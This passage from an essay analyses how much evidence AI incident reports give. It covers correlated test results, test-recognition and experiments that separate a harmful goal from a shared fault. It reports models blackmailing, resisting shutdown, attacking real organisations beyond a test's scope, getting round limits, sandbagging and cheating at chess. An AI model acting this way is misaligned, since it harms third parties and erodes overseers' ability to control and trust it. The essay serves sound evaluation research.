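Agreement among 16 models is also weaker evidence than 16 independent confirmations would be. If harmful choices were as strongly correlated between models as the mistaken judgements that Kohli measured, 16 models would provide about as much evidence as 2.3 independent ones. Nobody has shown that the same correlation applies, but a shared cause is plausible. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's later view that the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. Anthropic was explaining Claude's behaviour, but rival developers train on much of the same text, so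 a single cause could account for most of the agreement.

That explanation accounts for where the behaviour came from, but not for whether the models had a goal. Training text could equally have taught them to imitate a familiar story or given them a lasting drive to avoid replacement. Behaviour that comes from training can still be intentional, just as a murder can be intentional even if the murderer's upbringing explains his intentions.

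The researchers said the harmful behaviour emerged "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". They also said they knew of no such case in real use. The quotation is from the version of their text in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which used the text in a study of wording and may have edited it.

Their conclusion seems right if it means that the models did not resort to blackmail by accident. A model that finds compromising information, works out whom it could hurt and writes a threat has taken several coordinated steps. But when a scenario supplies the goal, strategic reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems that the model carries a goal from task to task. In some scenarios, the imaginary company had assigned the goal, and the models pursued it by means nobody had approved. The researchers also compared the models' behavior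 with and without particular pressures, which is better evidence about causes than repetition is.

Because the researchers chose the scenarios in advance and could count every run, there was no hidden selection of incidents of the kind that distorted the case against Lucia de Berk. But they designed those scenarios to bring out harmful behaviour, so the 96% can't be used to estimate how often models blackmail people at work.

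### Clean tests are correlated too

Correlated test results can also make a model look safer than it is. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models starting with Haiku 4.5 (released in October 2025) have achieved perfect scores on the agentic misalignment tests. The more independent tests these scores represent, the more reassuring they should be.

If a model fails a proportion p of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 - p)ⁿ. When n is large, this chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 independent clean runs, the failure rate is probably no higher than about 1%.

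But suppose the 300 runs are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in all ten runs of a scenario. Nine of the ten runs then add no information, which leaves only 30 independent observations. With no failures in any of the runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%, instead of the 1% it would be if all 300 were independent.

Real runs of one scenario will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. The formula for the effective number gives a rough idea of what happens there:

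| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Effective number of runs | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Even the last row assumes that the 30 scenarios are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet. If all 30 involve office email, the limit applies only to that kind of task.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Haiku 4.5 itself. The company chose not to report full results from an expanded version of the 2025 experiments, according to a passage from the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2025) quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). The tests tried to induce the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. They were many similar variants of three core scenarios, and in all three the model often remarked that it was probably in a test. Anthropic expected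 that the model had recognised the other variants as tests too, without mentioning it, and said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

If the variants of each scenario always pass or fail together, a perfect score amounts to only three independent observations. The rule of three is too crude for a sample that small, but an exact calculation puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehavior at 63%, so a model that would misbehave in more than half of comparable situations could still pass all three.

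A model that recognises it is being tested may change its behaviour in every scenario, and running more scenarios doesn't remove this shared cause. Suppose a model with a harmful goal would normally fail 1 run in 10, but has a 1 in 5 chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout. Then 300 clean runs can reduce the odds that a model has the goal by a factor of five at most, and 3,000 could do no better. If there were no chance of the model recognising the tests, 300 clean runs would be overwhelming evidence against the goal.

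The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this problem about the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, asking whether Anthropic would have observed the same things even if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test results are not evidence either way. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was such a model, but said that very little of this doubt came from the evidence in the card.

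Tests can also make a model look worse than it does in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks where an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised the success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A single misunderstanding of a test's purpose could therefore cause many failures across a set of tests, and those failures would be weak evidence about the model's goals.

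After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, a study on its Alignment Science Blog looked for misbehaviour in new simulated settings. It found agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. These findings are what one would expect if good behaviour in the old scenarios was only loosely connected with good behaviour in others, though they don't prove that the progress was illusory. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

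### Seven runs and one open connection

In July 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

Anthropic published a longer assessment in September and added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to find a secret piece of data on a simulated network. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

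Seven runs went wrong, in four incidents, but they were not seven independent failures. One outside company had built all the exercises, and every incident depended on the same kind of mistake in setting them up. Four of the seven runs were attempts at a single exercise, in which Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Multiplying seven small probabilities together would repeat Meadow's mistake of treating related events as independent.

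The open connection can't be the whole explanation. One of the four models stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, while others carried on despite strong evidence that it was. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had similar trouble in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Those nine runs come from one exercise, so they are not nine independent signs of a problem. But because the circumstances differed from those of the first exercise, the episode adds more to the suspicion that something was wrong with the model than further runs of the first exercise would have.

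Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, which happens to be close to the figure the Clark jury heard and is just as misleading. Most of those runs gave Claude no chance to attack a real system, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how often it would attack one if it could.

### The October 2026 report

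Anthropic then widened its search to less serious behaviour. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes examples in four categories. The table draws on Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), which lists the models and where Anthropic saw each kind of action.

| What Claude did | Models | Where |
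|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on outside servers through a software flaw | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Three public tests and an in-house test |
| Submitted forms on real websites when it should not have | Haiku 4.5, an unreleased research model | Two public tests and staff use |
| Got round a token or a fee to reach data | Mythos 5 | One public test and staff use |
| Used link-shortening services to get round a limit on one of its tools | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others | First noticed inside the company |

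The four categories of action may not have separate causes. Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. In one case, Mythos Preview needed to use a university's scientific tool, which was not working. The model found a flaw in a program on the university's server and used it to run the calculation there. Getting around a fee or a limit on the length of a web address is a milder example of persistence.

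Training could be a shared cause of these incidents. Models learn many skills by trial and error, with rewards for success, and a flawed exercise may reward a model for finding a loophole. Park explains that a model trained this way can learn that workarounds succeed and try them elsewhere, which is known as reward hacking. Anthropic did not show that reward hacking caused these incidents, and its September investigation of the more serious ones had found no single root cause.

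At least one case looks more like the result of a gap in the instructions than of persistence. Testers told Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, so the model had no restriction to work around. Persistence and gaps in instructions would together account for most of what the report describes, though nobody can be sure how many causes there were from the descriptions alone.

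Anthropic's search method limits what anyone can infer from the incidents. In July, Anthropic began reviewing test records for cases in which Claude had interacted with real websites in ways nobody intended. This search would not have found a model that met an obstacle and gave up, so it's unsurprising that the results are full of models that kept going. A common cause may also explain why the cases are alike, but part of the resemblance comes from the search.

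Other incidents may have gone unnoticed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police's system had marked the false tip as spam, so they did not know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip.

The report gives examples rather than rates, and it is hard to rule out even independent chance by counting incidents without knowing how many runs could have produced one. Anthropic runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times. If a sound model did something improper on 1 run in 1,000, there would be a 63% chance of at least one incident in 1,000 runs, and a million runs would produce about 1,000 incidents. The better argument against pure chance is what the models did, because finding a flaw in a server, copying the program's code and then using the flaw to finish a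 calculation is not a random slip.

### What Anthropic concluded about intent

In July, Anthropic said that the cybersecurity incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written in its reasoning.

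In its new assessment, Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The number of known incidents had grown only from three to four. Anthropic revised its view because it had examined the same behaviour more closely and experimented on the models.

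Anthropic's conclusion in October was similar but more tentative. The company wrote that Haiku 4.5 appeared to have been producing example content, "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal", and that further analysis might change its view of the cases. This is a reasonable reading of the false tip, since it is hard to think of a goal the tip would have served. But Anthropic has an interest in the answer, as a hospital does when its own managers investigate a cluster of deaths. The company has agreed to let METR, a research organisation, investigate the cybersecurity incidents independently.

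Persistence doesn't fit any of the three explanations well. Claude's actions served a purpose, so they were not a fault like misreading a folder name. But that purpose was to complete the task people had given it, so its developers had not intended the means but had intended the goal. An investigator could treat persistence as a fourth explanation. In the invented example, if excessive persistence had the same prior probability as a shared fault and caused incidents just as often, the probability of a harmful goal after three incidents would fall from 5% to about 2.6%, while the chance of another incident at the next opportunity would still be 1 in 10.

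## What evidence can tell a goal from a shared fault?

Laboratory findings helped Sally Clark and Kathleen Folbigg more than any recalculation of how rare their losses were. Tests found bacteria in samples from Clark's son Harry and a dangerous gene variant in Folbigg's two daughters. These findings mattered because they were easier to explain if the children had died naturally than if their mothers had killed them.

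An investigator who wants to know whether an AI model's incidents come from a harmful goal or a shared fault needs the same kind of evidence, with a likelihood ratio far from 1:

P(result | goal) / P(result | fault)

Another incident just like the last three may have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a fault in the weights can cause repeated incidents as reliably as a goal can.

Unlike a pathologist, the investigator can rerun the model from the same point hundreds of times with one detail changed, if the developer has kept the instructions, messages and files. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this work model forensics. It lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have benign explanations, such as a model mistaking a test for an attempt to trick it. The researchers chose the ten to make that point, so the list can't show how often the benign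 explanation is right. The post also notes that many incidents can't be rerun exactly, because the records are incomplete or the model was dealing with live outside services.

### Five tests

Suppose an AI agent keeps deleting a folder called "temp", which holds the logs people use to check its work. It may have a fault that makes it treat any folder with that name as rubbish, or it may have the goal of escaping oversight.

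| Test | What a fault predicts | What a goal predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the folder | The deletions stop | The deletions continue |
| Keep the name, but replace the logs with canteen menus | The deletions continue | The deletions stop or become rarer |
| Prevent the agent from deleting the folder | It gives up or reports a problem | It looks for another way to avoid being checked |
| Look at its other mistakes | They have nothing to do with oversight | They tend to weaken oversight |
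| Examine its reasoning and internal activity | It takes the files for rubbish | It connects deleting them with escaping oversight |

Renaming the folder removes the suspected trigger. Researchers ran a similar test in a study of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1, one of the ten cases in the post. The prompt included an instruction for the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed the instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction clearly caused most of the blackmail, but the result doesn't show whether it pushed a model with no goal of its own into drastic action or prompted a model to act on a goal it already had. Acting on a goal can require a trigger too, just as a thief who steals only from unlocked cars will stop when people lock them. The test can also miss a real trigger, because removing one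 trigger changes nothing if another is enough to cause the behavior.

Replacing the logs with menus keeps the trigger but changes what the supposed goal would gain. *Model Incrimination* describes using this method on the model Kimi K2 Thinking in a small programming job. Many old errors in the code blocked the job, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed them instead of fixing them as instructed. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised another programmer to leave the errors alone, but it never did. The paper concludes that the model tends to prefer less effort.

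It is hard to change an incentive without changing anything else. In another experiment, the documentation stated that a model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed, and some models deliberately did badly. An investigator could replace this with a consequence that doesn't affect the model, but that would also remove a hint that the developers wanted a low score. DeepSeek R1 often read the original passage as an instruction to fail. Researchers who tried many versions of the prompt on OpenAI's o3 found that it underperformed when the consequences affected its own deployment or training, but not when they affected something else. This was true even after the researchers removed a confusing sentence. They still disagree with the researchers who studied R1 about how much of o3's behaviour could be due to confusion.

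If the agent deleted the logs by mistake, a filter that holds destructive commands for human approval should solve the problem. An agent that wanted to escape oversight would look for another way to do it. But Claude's persistence in Anthropic's incidents shows that models also look for other ways to finish their assigned tasks, so the investigator has to ask what the alternatives have in common. If the agent's job was to free disk space and it responds to the filter by deleting some large video files, it is probably still trying to free disk space. If it asks a colleague to switch off the logging, the need for disk space no longer explains its behavior.

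Errors that all go in the same direction can come from a simple bias as well as from a goal. A faulty till that adds 10% to every amount overcharges customers all day, and so does a dishonest cashier. But when a customer returns something, the faulty till refunds 10% too much, whereas the cashier refunds too little. An investigator can look for cases where the model's usual mistake would work against its supposed goal.

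The last test examines the model's internal activity or its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. *Model Incrimination* treats this text as a good source of hypotheses that still need testing, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its action. In a study described in the Alignment Forum post, sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it then committed blackmail. Internal activity has the same problem. A probe may detect the idea of oversight only because the prompt mentions it, and one part of a model may cause an action while another represents disapproval of it. An internal signal would be much better evidence of a goal if it appeared across many tasks and if altering it changed what the model did.

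Few people outside the field could judge that kind of evidence for themselves. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests using internal methods to find a situation where the model does something anyone can see is very bad. But researchers must not search too hard, since with enough effort they might be able to make any model look misaligned.

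### The shutdown dispute

In 2025 the research organisation Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with being shut down. Partway through solving a series of maths problems, the models learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the later, fuller version of the study, which covered thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

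Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused. The instructions told them to finish the problems, and shutting down would prevent that, but nothing made clear which mattered more. The researchers built their own version of the experiment, varied the instructions, and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each:

| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
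|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown came before every other instruction, and how to do so | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after it had finished the problems | 100% |

Under the strict definition of compliance, a model that paused to save its answers counted as failing to comply, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that the model resisted shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The three conditions with 100% compliance gave the same result for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in 500 runs each.

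A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated part of this with Palisade's original software. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23% in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted with wording like DeepMind's, but by the rule of three, 100 runs without resistance are still compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

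Palisade's own clearer instructions worked less well. According to Thorstad, asking the models to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction also said it applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Telling it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut the rate to 2%. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wordings in their experiment and found them less effective than their own, so part of the disagreement may come from small differences in phrasing.

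These falling rates don't distinguish well between confusion and a wish to survive. A confused model would comply more often as the instructions became clearer, and so would a model that wanted to survive but wanted even more to obey. The test in which the shutdown came after the problems were finished is more useful, because a model that wanted to survive would still have had a reason to resist, while one that only wanted to finish its task would not. None of the three models resisted. The researchers also threatened to wipe the model, but they kept the strict instruction in place, which could have overridden a weak wish to survive. They accepted that such a mild preference might exist.

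Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to complete their task, and say they never claimed to have found a survival instinct. People still disagree about how worrying that is. Some AI safety researchers think it hardly matters whether a model values its own survival, because an agent with almost any task can work out that it will fail if somebody turns it off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent reasons to seek the same things, such as survival and resources. Others reply that instructions can limit a goal that comes from them, whereas a goal in the model's weights would persist across tasks.

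The experiments support the second group's distinction for the models DeepMind tested, but DeepMind did not test Grok 4. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for Grok 4's 67%, because by then the instruction addressed the conflict that was supposed to be confusing. Grok 4 may have had a stronger drive to finish. Thorstad also points out that Palisade studied one kind of task, in which resisting shutdown did no significant harm, so the results are weak evidence about what models would do in a catastrophe.

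### Lessons from a Chimp

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises broader objections to experiments like these. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", many people thought she had invented a phrase. Few researchers asked how often apes produced apt combinations by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting it without realising.

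Summerfield and colleagues thought that scheming research also relied too much on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also found that many studies lacked proper control conditions. For example, one study reported that models often cheated at chess, but it counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. The model might also have been playing badly. This criticism matters less for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They suggested a harmless comparison for the shutdown experiments. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may waver between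 them. If models waver just as much over desserts as over being shut down, the wavering is no evidence of a wish to survive.

To explain why one incident isn't enough, they describe a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. They argue that we can't tell whether this was cheating or a mistake until we know whether it keeps happening. But a player with poor eyesight will also keep making bad calls. It would be more informative to check whether the player's bad calls help the opponent as often as they help the player.

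A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments welcomed the paper and agreed that controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave. He thought controls mattered less when the aim was to find failures in a model's safety training, since one clear counterexample refutes the claim that the model always follows its rules. He is right, although the counterexample doesn't show why the model broke its rules.

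He disagreed more strongly about language. Summerfield and colleagues had objected to describing models as if they had beliefs and desires, and compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. He replied that a character can have beliefs and desires even if the actor doesn't share them, and that people who use a model are mostly dealing with one character, the assistant. The five tests don't require settling this disagreement, because an assistant character that pursued the same harmful end across many tasks would be dangerous whether or not the underlying model "really" wanted anything.

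*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts several of these criticisms, including that experiments may show what a model can do when prompted rather than what it tends to do. It looks for incidents in real use instead. These are more realistic, but collecting them from public reports brings back the problems of the hospital data. People report the striking cases, and nobody knows how many uneventful ones there were.

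Another team at the institute responded with a much larger controlled experiment. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) put 23 models into 11 scenarios where the models could do something their users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting down the AI. The team varied 12 features independently across more than 600,000 runs. Six were "strategic" features that should matter to a model pursuing a goal, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its aims and the humans'. The other six, which included the date and the amount of irrelevant text, should not affect what the model had to gain.

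In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the two groups of features explained about equal shares of the changes in behaviour, though the strategic share ranged from roughly 30% to 70% across models. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the humans', multiplied the odds of misconduct by about 1.5. The institute takes this as evidence that earlier examples partly reflected genuine misalignment. It also acknowledges that the even split depends on which 12 features the team chose, and that a conflict might increase misconduct by drawing the model's attention to the opportunity rather than by giving it a motive.

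Järviniemi and colleagues also identified a mistake similar to testing Lucia de Berk on the same cluster that had made her a suspect. Suppose researchers threaten a model with replacement and keep rewriting the scenario until it misbehaves. When they remove the threat, the model behaves better, and they conclude that it was protecting itself. But they had selected a version that happened to produce misbehavior with the threat in place, so almost any change would probably have reduced it. To avoid this, the team developed its scenarios using randomly chosen models and random combinations of features.

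### Systematic errors and goals

A goal ought to produce some consistency, so another approach is to measure how consistently models go wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error has a systematic part, called bias, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time, and an inconsistent part, called variance, such as choosing a different wrong answer on each attempt. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

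The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest questions. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

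Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The results make it less plausible that these models were pursuing a wrong goal at every opportunity. But the models date from 2025, most of the questions had known answers, and dividing errors into bias and variance doesn't separate goals from faults.

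A systematic error can come from a simple misunderstanding. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment who confused angles with their cosines made the same mistake on every relevant input, and their programs wanted nothing. A goal can also produce errors that look inconsistent. For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues measured error as a squared difference from the correct result. Apply the same measure to misconduct, scoring 1 when a model misbehaves and 0 when it doesn't. If it misbehaves with probability p, then

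error = p, bias² = p², variance = p(1 - p)

and the error-incoherence is 1 - p. An agent that misreads a folder name and deletes the folder every time scores 0, which is perfectly systematic. An agent that deliberately sabotages one task in ten, to avoid attracting attention, scores 0.9, which looks like a mess. The measure treats each task separately, so it can't show that the saboteur's rare failures all serve the same end.

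Hägele and colleagues recognise that some bias may come from the training objective rather than from the model's failure to learn it. If developers reward the wrong thing, a model can learn to do it very consistently. The study's tasks had little bias of this kind, but Hägele and colleagues expect it to make up more of the error as models improve.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these experiments rely on models behaving in tests roughly as they would elsewhere. Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was probably in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its good behaviour. Other models behave worse when they recognise a test. The Alignment Forum post describes Gemini models that worked out which kind of misconduct a scenario was testing for and deliberately committed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro often took such scenarios to be puzzles that called for an unconventional solution, or simulations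 with no real consequences.

To measure how often this happened in the shutdown experiment, the DeepMind researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the reasoning from its own runs, and people checked a sample of the classifications. Among the runs in which the model had no advance warning and didn't comply, 33% included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Among those in which it had been warned and still didn't comply, 89% did. This single suspicion may therefore explain most of the failures that remained after the warning.

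As Hsu and Arnesen's results suggested, one mistaken idea about what tests are for can affect a model's behaviour in many tests. Suppose an investigator runs four different scenarios. A model with a harmful goal would misbehave in all of them, while a faulty model would misbehave in each with a probability of 1 in 10. If the results were independent, four failures would multiply the odds that the model has a harmful goal by 10,000. But suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that a faulty model takes all such scenarios for a game and plays the villain. A faulty model would then fail all four with a probability of about 1 in 20, so four failures would multiply the odds by only about 20, and so would forty. If a model may recognise tests and behave well in all of them, the value of repeated clean results is limited in the same way.

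Researchers tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew that its shortcuts were wrong by letting it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. A model that wanted to hide its shortcuts should choose a narrow review more often after taking one. Kimi never showed that pattern, but it might have recognised the test, failed to understand the choice, or been willing to take shortcuts but not to cover them up. The researchers concluded that its laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of anything worse. They recommend collecting several lines of evidence that don't share the same weaknesses.

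### One experiment against a hundred repeats

In the previous section's invented example, the odds of a goal against a shared fault were 1 to 19 after three incidents. Suppose the investigator has time for another hundred runs of the agent that deletes the "temp" folder.

Repeating the original situation a hundred times can at most double the odds that a goal, rather than a fault, caused the deletions if half of all the possible faults would cause them as reliably as the goal would.

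The other option is to run the agent fifty times with the logs in the folder and fifty times with canteen menus instead. Before starting, the investigator estimates how likely the deletion rate is to fall by at least half when the menus replace the logs. Assuming the agent wants to escape oversight, the investigator estimates 80% rather than something higher, because the agent might delete the menus too out of habit. Assuming it has a fault, the estimate is 4% rather than zero, because the swap might accidentally change something that triggers the fault. The likelihood ratio for such a fall is then 80/4, or 20.

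| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a goal against a fault | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three incidents | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Then a hundred repeats | At most 2 | At most 2 to 19 | At most 9.5% |
| Or the experiment, if deletions fall by at least half | 20 | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| Or the experiment, if they don't | 0.21 | 1 to 91 | 1.1% |

For the same number of runs, the experiment changes the investigator's opinion much more, whichever way it turns out.

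The 80% and 4% are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. Researchers could make better guesses by practising on models whose motives they already know. The Alignment Forum post proposes building pairs of models that do the same harmful thing, one deliberately and one by mistake, and checking whether investigators can tell them apart.

Running the experiment a thousand times instead of a hundred would measure the deletion rates more precisely but would hardly raise the ratio above 20, because the 4% reflects doubt about the design. A different experiment could raise it. If the investigator also stopped the agent from deleting the folder, and the agent then tried to get the logging switched off, that result might also have a ratio of 20. Together the two results would bring the odds to 400 to 19, a probability of about 95%, provided the agent had not taken both experiments for the same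 kind of test.
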